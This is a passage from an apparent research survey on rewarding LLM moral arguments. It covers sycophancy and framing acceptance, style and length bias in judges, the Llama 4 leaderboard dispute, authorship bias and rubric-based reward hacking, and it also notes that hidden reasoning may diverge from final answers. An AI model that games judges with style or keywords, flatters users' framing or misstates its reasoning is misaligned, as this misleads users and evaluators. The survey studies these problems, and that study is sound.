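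Consistency is also easy to produce. Four examples in the prompt reduced flips more than training did, even when the examples were random. But with the random examples, the model called 103 of 587 easy scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 with no examples.

Two further runs each changed one part of the design. In one, the researchers removed the mask, so that training also adjusted the hidden reasoning. In the other, they replaced the dilemmas from novels with machine-written ones. Both runs reduced presentation flips about as much as the main run did. Training on the machine-written dilemmas still produced most of the same register at nearly full strength, so the model did not pick it up from the novels.

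Both runs ended with more moral sycophancy than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points, slightly above the untrained model. The researchers ran each design only once, so the main run's flat result may be luck. On the fables, removing the mask recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points the main run lost. It also raised framing acceptance by another 5.8 points.

With masking, the overlap in wording between the hidden reasoning and the final answer fell by 35 percent in the main run. Readers therefore have less assurance that the argument in the answer is the one that led the model to its verdict, though the drop does not prove that the answers misrepresent the reasoning.

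### Is the user's premise the cheapest one?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offer one explanation for both the model's decisiveness and its acceptance of the prompt's framing. Training for verdicts teaches the model to produce them, and the easiest premise to base a verdict on is whatever the prompt already states. The reward doesn't penalize a false premise, so training doesn't push the model to look for a better one.

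Decisiveness could plausibly cause framing acceptance, and some of the evidence fits. Framing acceptance rose in all three training runs, and the in-context examples made the model both more direct and more accepting of the user's framing. But if this explanation were right, the two should rise together, and they often don't. The targeted examples produced more direct and more consistent answers than the random ones, but much less framing acceptance (29.0 percent compared with 81.4 percent). This comparison is not quite fair, because the targeted examples were designed to discourage sycophancy. The run without the mask is stronger evidence against the explanation, because it acquired a weaker version of the decisive register than the main run but accepted the user's framing more often.

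The word "cheapest" also suggests that the model takes a shortcut, in which case its hidden reasoning should be shorter when it accepts the framing. In the main run it was longer, averaging 407 words compared with 319. Posts that are hard to assess may lead to both longer reasoning and more acceptance, so this result does not refute the explanation, but it does not support it either. The researchers say they have not tested whether framing acceptance rises with decisiveness during training.

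A simpler possible explanation is that the training prompts directly taught the model to accept what it is told. Each prompt presents the facts of the dilemma as settled, names the two values in conflict and instructs the model to stay within one framework. The solver has already removed the dilemmas whose translation allows a compromise. A model that questioned the description or looked for a third option would be departing from its instructions every time. Adding some dilemmas with a false or missing premise, and rewarding answers that point out the problem, would help test this explanation.

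Evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests that models don't need a special reward to learn to accept a user's framing. In the human preference data they examined, the preferred answers accepted the user's framing no more often than the rejected ones. Training a Llama model specifically to challenge unwarranted framing had little effect. Models may accept the user's framing by default, and a reward for argument quality may do nothing to discourage it.

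### How much the tests can show

The size of the increase in framing acceptance is uncertain. When the trained and untrained models each scored their own answers, the rates were 7.5 and 5.2 percent, respectively. When the large model scored the same answers, the rates were 58.6 and 54.3 percent. The two scoring methods agreed on individual answers little more often than chance would predict. Both showed an increase, but the researchers ask readers to trust only its direction.

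Measuring moral sycophancy requires no judge, because the model answers with one of two labels, but the retold stories can distort the result. Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 percent of them had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the narrator did wrong, clearing both people may be the right response. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 points. Two people can also quarrel without either behaving badly, and a model can express this only by clearing both.

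These flaws affect the scores both before and after training, so the comparison is more reliable than either score alone. But they could hide an improvement. A model with better moral judgment would still clear both people wherever that was correct, and the benchmark would still count those answers as sycophantic.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, add that the forum's verdicts are not moral ground truth. They found that one DeepSeek model cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the developer interface, but in 43.0 percent through the public chat website. A rate measured in the laboratory may therefore differ from the rate in a product.

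De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe MORABLES as the only one of their benchmarks with unambiguous right answers. That description is generous, because Marcuzzo and colleagues had to replace a moral or a wrong option in 152 of the fables, and they suggest that finding a story's moral may be open-ended. They also warn that models have probably seen most of the fables and their morals during earlier training. The drop in accuracy might therefore mean that the model recalls less rather than understands less. In either case, recognizing a fable's intended moral doesn't show that a model knows what someone ought to do.

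The model's size may matter more than any of this. The small judge was least consistent when judging logic and most consistent when judging rhetoric, while the large judge showed the reverse. A tournament judged by the large model might reward different arguments, but the researchers did not train with it as the judge. They also used the same weights for the writer and the judge, so they cannot tell whether the new register comes from the model judging its own work or from rewarding argument quality in general.

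The researchers measured the trained model's wording and its answers to other questions, but they also had no person check whether its arguments had more believable premises or conclusions that followed more often. The model might be writing better arguments while its verdicts on the benchmarks stay the same. The experiment is good evidence that this reward did not improve moral judgment in a small model, but it doesn't show whether the arguments became more or less sound.

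### Rewarding the verdicts of a chosen framework

A developer can get a clearer reward by settling the moral premises beforehand. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three separate runs, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They had Claude Sonnet 4 work out which action each framework favors in the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. Claude labeled killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing to kill him as the choice under the other two frameworks.

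The model earned 3 points for choosing the labeled action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. An and Du trained it on 119 scenarios where the frameworks disagree and tested it on 50 others, with a prompt that mentioned no framework.

An and Du report large gains for two of the three frameworks. The model's scores for the three add up to 1. Its utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in one run, and its deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 in another. Training for virtue ethics produced no gain over the starting score of 0.586. They suggest that the model already leaned toward virtue ethics, but that hardly explains why this score could not go higher, given that the utilitarian score reached 0.964.

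The scale exaggerates the changes. It uses a softmax, a formula that turns the three frameworks' raw scores into shares and magnifies the differences more when its "temperature" is lower. The raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 no framework's share could exceed 0.58. A score of 0.964 requires a much lower temperature. The reported scores are also each run's best on the test scenarios, and the deontological score declined after the halfway point.

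Even so, An and Du's model clearly changed its choices on scenarios it had not seen. This is compatible with the result from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred, whatever its verdict. An and Du had an answer key, and their model learned to follow it. But the key records Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of what a utilitarian would do, so a high score shows that a choice is right only if utilitarianism is true and Claude has applied it correctly.

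The reward also measures little of the model's reasoning. An and Du capped the keyword bonus so that a wrong choice full of keywords earns at most 1 point, while a right choice with none earns 3. The cap protects the choice of action, but adding keywords can still earn the model up to 2 more points whatever it chooses, and no part of the reward checks whether the choice follows from the reasons given. In the tournament, which had no such bonus, Kantian vocabulary became rarer even in answers to Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

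## Removing style and authorship from the rating

If raters reward length and confident wording as well as good reasons, a developer can try to keep style and authorship from affecting the rating. The tournament's length penalty was a simple attempt, but the answers still grew longer. Other methods estimate the effect of style and subtract it (style control), train a reward model to separate length from quality, rewrite every argument in the same plain prose, or hide who wrote it. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on chatbot answers, scientific proposals and literary writing. Few of the studies concern moral or political argument, and no published study seems to have tested style control or plain rewriting on moral arguments.

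### Subtracting the effect of style

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added style to the formula. With one style feature, the log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ become

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (s_i - s_j) + \gamma z_{ij}.$$

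Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_{ij}$ is how much more of the feature answer $i$ has than answer $j$, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favor that feature. One regression estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together. It can separate them because the same model's answers vary in how much of the feature they have. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answer is the longer one, the estimated $\gamma$ for length is positive.

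Suppose one model has a log-odds advantage of 0.5 over another, so it wins 62 percent of their comparisons. Its answers are 1.2 units longer on the regression's scale, and the length coefficient $\gamma$ is 0.25. Length then accounts for 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 of the advantage. The leaderboard ranks the model by the remaining advantage of 0.2, which corresponds to winning 55 percent of comparisons.

LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with between 0.019 and 0.031 for the other three features. With these controls, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Anthropic's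 Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and the leading model stayed first.

The method's weakness is that longer answers may also be better. Suppose quality rises by $\lambda$ on average with each extra unit of length, because there is room for another reason. The regression accounts for quality only through each model's overall strength, so the estimated coefficient on length is $\gamma + \lambda$, and subtracting it removes both. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and calls its analysis observational. The problem is serious for moral arguments, since an argument that answers an objection is usually longer than one that ignores it.

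### The Llama 4 dispute

A dispute over a Meta model in April 2025 showed how much appeal can remain after controlling for style. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it released a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that model's head-to-head results, added the released version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

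The experimental version had ranked second. With style control on, it ranked fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports. The released version ranked 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If style control had removed everything the customization added, the two versions should have ranked close together. The customization may also have improved the model's substance, and the rankings come from slightly different dates, but a gap of 27 places is hard to explain that way. Voters were probably responding in large part to something other than length or formatting.

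In the same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to LMArena's controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used a Google model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as style lowered Grok 3 and the experimental Llama in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

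The list of controls keeps growing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard from September 2025, adds a control for the time an answer takes to load. Each new control corrects for a feature that someone has already noticed. LMArena's controls would not remove the reward for information density, because an answer can make more claims in the same number of words.

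### Separating length from quality

Researchers addressed the problem of length in automated evaluation before LMArena did. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the chatbot, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the prompt. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

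One test of how easily a developer could game the score was to tell the baseline model to be concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent without the length correction, and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent with it. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

That higher correlation shows that the corrected benchmark had moved closer to human preferences, but not necessarily closer to quality, because LMSYS found four months later that Chatbot Arena's own votes favored length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. A developer could also game the correction by truncating the answers that a model was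 getting wrong, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length coefficient to prevent this.

A leaderboard can correct its scores afterwards, but a training reward has to be right before training begins. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs whose sum predicts which answer people prefer. Its training pushes one output to correlate with answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other as the reward. This reward's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy at predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained with this reward to those from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

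In the same experiment, however, the length-free reward matched people's preferences 82.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the reward scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for an ordinary reward model. A reward can therefore have a near-zero correlation with length across all answers and still clearly favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in best-of-n sampling.

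Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and judges have since come to differ more from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other used plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The table shows the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias. The last column gives accuracy on questions where one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, first with a single verdict and then with the order swapped.

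| Judge | Favors markdown | Favors padding | Accuracy, one order → both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0% → 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% → 62.3% |

A length penalty suited to Llama would overcorrect Claude, which already tended to choose against padded answers. A penalty would also work against a correct preference, since all five judges chose the longer answer at least 88 percent of the time when it was longer because it was complete. The preference for markdown was larger than most of the preferences for length. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 percent of the time. The human sample is small,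 but the gap is wide. Soumik recommends that developers put answers into one format before judging them, or tell the judge to ignore formatting.

### Rewriting everything in plain prose

A more thorough method than removing bullet points is to have another model rewrite each argument in the same plain style and show the judge only the rewritten version. In principle, this also removes features that nobody thought to list, such as a habit of writing "must".

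*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, although it studied scientific ideas and used rewriting to test judges rather than to correct them. A DeepSeek model restated each of 600 ideas from machine learning papers in several styles, including plain, verbose, overconfident and visionary. The model also wrote versions with weaker substance, such as a "hollow" one that kept the persuasive presentation but dropped the support. Restyling the ideas changed about 16 percent of a judge's top 30.

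Two annotators checked 40 of the plain versions against the originals and found that 95 percent kept the substance. That is a good rate for a single argument, but if a rewriter changes the substance of 5 percent of arguments, a group of sixteen contains at least one altered argument 56 percent of the time. Best-of-n selection would then favor the altered argument whenever the change improved it.

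Rewriters could easily improve moral arguments by accident. If someone argues that eating meat is good because it is natural, a helpful rewriter might supply the missing premise, and the judge would then credit the author with a valid argument that the author never gave. If "natural" changes its meaning halfway through, the rewriter might settle on one meaning and repair the fault. Users would still get the faulty original, because the rewriting happens only during rating. Rewriters could just as easily weaken an argument. One that treats "usually" as a hedge might turn "what is natural is usually good" into "what is natural is good", which is much easier to refute.

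No format is neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a conflict from another viewpoint changed many models' verdicts, so requiring all arguments to be in the third person could favor one side.

A simpler alternative is to leave the text unchanged and ask the judge to allow for style, but this barely helped in the experiments with scientific ideas. Ji and colleagues found that four general-purpose judges scored a strong, plainly written idea above a weak, polished one 55 percent of the time, and 57 percent when told to consider the influence of style. The figure rose to 90 percent when a small model, trained for the purpose, gave the judge a note identifying the style of each text and warning against rewarding it. However, the small model had learned to recognize particular styles, so it may miss new ones.

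### Hiding the author and swapping the order

Raters may also respond to who they think wrote an argument. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about reasoning. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained one of eight kinds of fallacy, including appeals to nature. Everyone saw the same sorts of comment, but the label said the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or there was no label.

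Fallacious comments scored 2.40 out of 5 without a label, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 3.35 when labeled as human-written. Comments without a fallacy scored about 3.8 whatever the label. The human label therefore cut the gap between comments with and without a fallacy from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants who saw the label "human" or "human with AI help" also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

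An authorship label matters even in ordinary preference training, where a model writes both answers. The label cannot favor either answer directly, but it can change how well raters tell them apart. On these figures, developers lose little by telling raters that a machine wrote the arguments, but could lose a lot by letting them assume a person did.

Labels made much less difference to persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether people thought an AI or a human expert had written the message, or didn't know who had. This is compatible with the results of Nahar and colleagues, who found that labels had little effect on comments without fallacies,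 because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages. Hiding authorship would therefore have little effect on a reward based on belief change.

Authorship labels have mixed effects on ratings of writing other than arguments. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice at 3.91 when it was labeled as human-written and 3.60 when it was labeled as AI-written. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on ratings of very short stories.

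Model judges can be biased by authorship as well. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had people and 13 models choose between literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4. Swapping the labels changed the share who chose the imitation by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. By contrast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the news comments much the same under every label. Models may do better with fallacies because a fallacy can be identified, while literary merit is a matter of taste. Judging a moral argument involves both identifying errors and some matters of taste.

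The supposed author's nationality can change how models rate political statements. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on political and social topics. Average agreement was usually above 90 percent when no source was named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. One DeepSeek model rated its agreement with a defense of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China", because the statement contradicted the view expected of a Chinese person. Developers can prevent this kind of bias by leaving out the author's name and nationality.

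It is harder to hide that a machine wrote a text. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is one of the few studies of this kind to use moral arguments. Its 153 raters read short justifications that people and two early GPT-3.5 models had written for choices in 60 scenarios, including the trolley problem. The justifications were unlabeled, but raters guessed the source correctly 64 percent of the time for one model and 71 percent for the other, partly from length, typing errors and the use of "I". They agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whoever the actual writer was. But in the dilemmas where one must harm someone directly, they agreed more with justifications the newer model had actually written.

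Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI, but part of the effect may arise because raters first disliked a justification and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Either way, removing the authorship label does not make a rating blind. Rewriting the justifications in plain prose would help, since it removes typing errors and can standardize length and pronouns.

The simplest control is to swap the order of presentation and count a flipped verdict as a tie, as in the tournament. Soumik found almost no bias toward either position when the two answers were identical. When they differed, swapping still produced many ties, and accuracy fell, as the table shows, because some of the discarded verdicts had been right. This matters on a benchmark, where a tie counts as an error. It matters less in training, because it is better for the model to learn nothing from a tie than to learn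 the wrong thing from a wrong verdict.

### When the decoration is part of the argument

All these methods assume that style can be separated from substance, which is often not true in moral argument. A rewriter told to cut colorful examples might delete the short, vivid sentence "Smallpox is natural too." That sentence is a counterexample to the premise that what is natural is good, and without it the argument gives the reader no reason to reject the premise.

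Descriptions of suffering are harder to classify as evidence or decoration. Someone arguing against long solitary confinement might describe a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day in a small cell and begins to hear voices. A plain version might say that solitary confinement causes psychological distress. That is true, but a noisy dormitory can cause distress too, and a reader judging whether the punishment is excessive needs to know how severe the distress is. The description of the prisoner conveys this, but it can mislead if the case is very unusual. Whether it counts as evidence therefore depends on how typical the case is, which can't be determined from word count or tone.

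Controlling for emotional tone would be especially risky when rating moral arguments. LMArena's tone categories describe how cheerful or hostile a chatbot sounds, which rarely bears on whether its answer is right. But a moral argument may sound grave because its subject is serious.

### How much a control has to remove

Defenders of these methods can reply that a control doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to weaken the pull of appeal by more than it weakens the pull of quality. To see what this requires, take the case from the earlier Goodhart calculation in which appeal varies twice as much as quality and is unrelated to it. Suppose a control removes part of the variance of appeal from the rating, and perhaps part of the variance of quality too. If it leaves a share $k$ of quality's variance and an amount $v$ of appeal's, and the parts are independent, the gain in quality from choosing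 the highest-rated of sixteen arguments is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k + v}} \times 1.77.$$

| What the control removes | Gain in quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 |
| Half of appeal | 1.02 |
| Half of appeal and a quarter of quality | 0.80 |
| Half of appeal and half of quality | 0.56 |

So a partial control can help, as the reply claims. Removing half of the appeal raises the gain by more than a quarter, even though the model can still exploit the other half. But the benefit disappears if the control also removes about a quarter of what makes the arguments good, and beyond that point the developer would do better with no control. For chatbot answers, a partial control probably helps, because most formatting has little to do with correctness. For moral arguments, it could help or hurt, depending on how many examples and descriptions it removes.

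A developer can measure this instead of guessing, by adapting three tests that Ji and colleagues used on scientific ideas:

- Write the same argument in several styles and see how far its score moves.
- Damage a copy, for instance by deleting a premise or letting a word change its meaning, and count how often the score falls.
- Set the sound original in plain prose against the damaged copy in polished prose, and count how often the original wins.

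The developer would run all three with and without the control. Measuring style sensitivity alone is not enough, because a judge that gives everything the same score has none. In one of the experiments, a model built to review scientific papers gave scores that hardly changed with style, but it also never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one.

These tests use arguments written before training, so they cannot detect new ways to please readers that the model learns during training. Someone has to repeat them on the trained model's arguments and check whether features outside the list have become more common, as "must" and "should" did in the tournament. The developer could also check whether a plain rewrite has removed evidence by asking readers of the original and readers of the plain rewrite the same questions about the case, such as how long the prisoner spends alone and how common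 such treatment is. If readers of the rewrite do worse, the rewriter has cut information they needed.

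## Checking a moral argument premise by premise

A developer can have raters score what soundness depends on, instead of trying to remove the influence of an argument's appeal from its rating. Someone first rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises. A logician or a program then tests whether the conclusion follows. If it does, raters score each premise separately, without seeing the conclusion. This makes it harder for them to reward fluent prose, or to mark an argument down because they dislike its conclusion.

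### Singer's argument for giving aid

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than they do. He wrote the article in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. In outline, the argument runs:

> 1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
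> 2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to prevent it.
> 3. By giving to famine relief, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
>
> Therefore, we ought to give to famine relief.

Singer prefers a stronger principle than premise 2, on which we must prevent anything bad unless doing so requires sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. But he says premise 2 is enough for his argument. He illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes.

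Writing the argument out like this exposes a small gap. Premise 2 implies that we ought to prevent the suffering, but the conclusion is that we ought to give money. Someone who could prevent the same suffering by working in a refugee camp would satisfy the premise without giving anything. We can close the gap by weakening the conclusion to "we ought to give to famine relief or prevent the same suffering in some other way".

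Raters have to test an argument's validity before they score its premises, because true premises can appear to support a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Singer gives the example of an argument with two premises. The first is that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees. The second is that I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances. The argument concludes that I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises and says the argument looks sound, and raters who scored only the premises would give it high marks. But the conclusion leaves out the condition in the first premise. It follows only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and they won't.

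### From doubts about premises to a score

Suppose a rater's confidence in Singer's three premises is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the rater's doubts, 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.3. In general, if $p_i$ is the rater's confidence in premise $i$,

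$$P(\text{conclusion}) \geq 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i).$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes established this bound before the philosopher Ernest Adams made it central to a logic of uncertain premises. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) illustrates it with a matchbox. If two broken matches are 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as the box and lie lengthwise inside it, they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. The length of each match represents the probability of one premise, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true.

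If Singer's premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. If the rater's doubts overlap as much as possible, it is 0.6, the same as for the weakest premise. Separate scores don't show how the doubts are related, so they guarantee only that the probability is at least 0.3. For the conclusion, 0.3 is a minimum rather than an estimate, since there might be other reasons to give aid.

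Using the bound as a training reward would penalize authors for being explicit. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers, language models and other sources. The arguments have eight premises on average, and about 41 percent of the premises are unstated. If a rater is 95 percent confident in each of eight premises, the bound guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 0.6. At 90 percent confidence, that minimum falls to 0.2. An author who packs several assumptions into one vague premise may therefore outscore an author who lists them. To compare arguments fairly, a developer would have to reconstruct them in similar detail and drop any premise that the conclusion doesn't need.

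Averaging the scores would remove the penalty for length, but it would hide fatal errors. An argument with nine certain premises and one false one would average 0.9 even though it is unsound.

In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested premise-by-premise scoring on reviewers' criticisms of AI papers. Fifteen graduate students judged 1,748 premises from 422 criticisms. Language models agreed with the students significantly better when they scored the premises separately than when they scored each criticism as a whole. Even so, agreement was only moderate, at 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models would probably do worse on moral premises, since a rater can check many premises about a paper by reading it.

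### How well programs reconstruct arguments

Researchers were translating ethics into formal logic before language models could help. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes a way to encode an ethical theory so that a proof assistant can check reasoning within it. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 translated moral principles and facts into a logic programming language so that a solver could check explanations of why an act is wrong.

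Ryu, Chu and colleagues built a system that handles ordinary prose on any subject. A language model looks for fallacies, lists the premises and conclusion, and translates them into logic. A solver, like the one that screened dilemmas for the tournament, tests validity and deletes unused premises. The model then translates the result back into English, and a judge checks that it is accurate, complete and free of padding. If a check fails, the model tries again.

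When the researchers simply prompted models to reconstruct arguments, 39 to 81 percent of the reconstructions were valid, depending on the model. All of the full system's reconstructions were valid, as expected, because the system revises its output until the solver accepts it. The system was only slightly more faithful to the original arguments than the best prompted model, GPT-5.2. Excluding ties, the judge preferred GPT-5.2's reconstructions to the system's in 48.8 percent of comparisons.

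In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested this skill on ethics. They took arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Models had to recover each argument's conclusion from its premises, and its premises from its conclusion. Answers were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right claims and adds few wrong ones. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

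Much of the shortfall came from the test. Models often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one, or split a single claim into two correct halves and got no credit. When the researchers chose the best instructions for each of five newer models, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.68. Telling a model how many premises to find helped most. Removing the source passage barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models already knew these well-known arguments. The test may therefore overstate how well they would reconstruct an unfamiliar one. Kierans and colleagues report no human baseline, and they do not score whether the reconstructed arguments are valid or have true premises.

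### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Other researchers divide moral reasoning into parts without reconstructing the argument. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to pick out the morally relevant features of each scenario, weigh them, say why they matter, reach an overall judgment and identify missing information. Nearly 600 members of the public then compared pairs of responses on each of the five tasks.

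Six models did at least as well as people without philosophical training on twelve scenarios from published datasets. But on new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Those models are now old, but testing with scenarios that include only the relevant facts still leaves part of the reasoning untested.

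Raters did not favor professional philosophers' responses over other people's. The philosophers may have reasoned no better, or the raters may have failed to recognize better reasoning. Asking raters five questions instead of one does not settle which explanation is right, because every question is still about which response they prefer. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the ratings.

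A rubric replaces these preferences with a list of specific criteria. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful), and a model judges whether a response meets it. On average, the reasoning of the 14 models tested met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about "logical process". The "logical process" criteria cover how a response weighs considerations against each other, not whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

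Chiu and colleagues also wanted rubrics that would not favor one conclusion. One group of experts wrote strong reasoning for a randomly chosen side of 30 dilemmas, and a second group argued the other side. The two groups' average scores were nearly the same, 0.53 and 0.55. But this test would miss most such bias because the sides were assigned at random. Even if every rubric strongly favored one conclusion, each group would have argued for the favored one about half the time, so their averages would still be similar. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would have been a better test.

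Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the rubrics make models look worse than they are. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that were too specific to expect most good answers to meet, such as those that combined two demands. It changed 44 percent of the criteria, after review by a second model. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

Easier criteria would raise scores whether or not the originals were unfair, so the increase alone is little evidence that they were. Zhu and Lazar have better evidence from the rubrics that the three strongest models wrote themselves, which covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. The models evidently knew most of the relevant considerations, even if they left some out of their answers. But the rewritten rubrics barely distinguish between models, which would make them a weak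 training signal. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9. Zhu and Lazar also say that there is still no formal way to check the validity of such answers.

### When the rubric becomes the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when developers train on rubric scores. Their questions came from medicine and science, not ethics. The reward was

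$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

An imaginary rubric for Singer's question shows how this works for a moral argument. It gives +3 for describing the refugees' suffering, +2 for considering the cost to the giver, +2 for answering an objection and −3 for misstating what relief can achieve. An argument that does all four earns 4 points out of a possible 7, even though its central factual premise is false. An honest argument that describes the suffering but omits the objection and the cost to the giver earns only 3.

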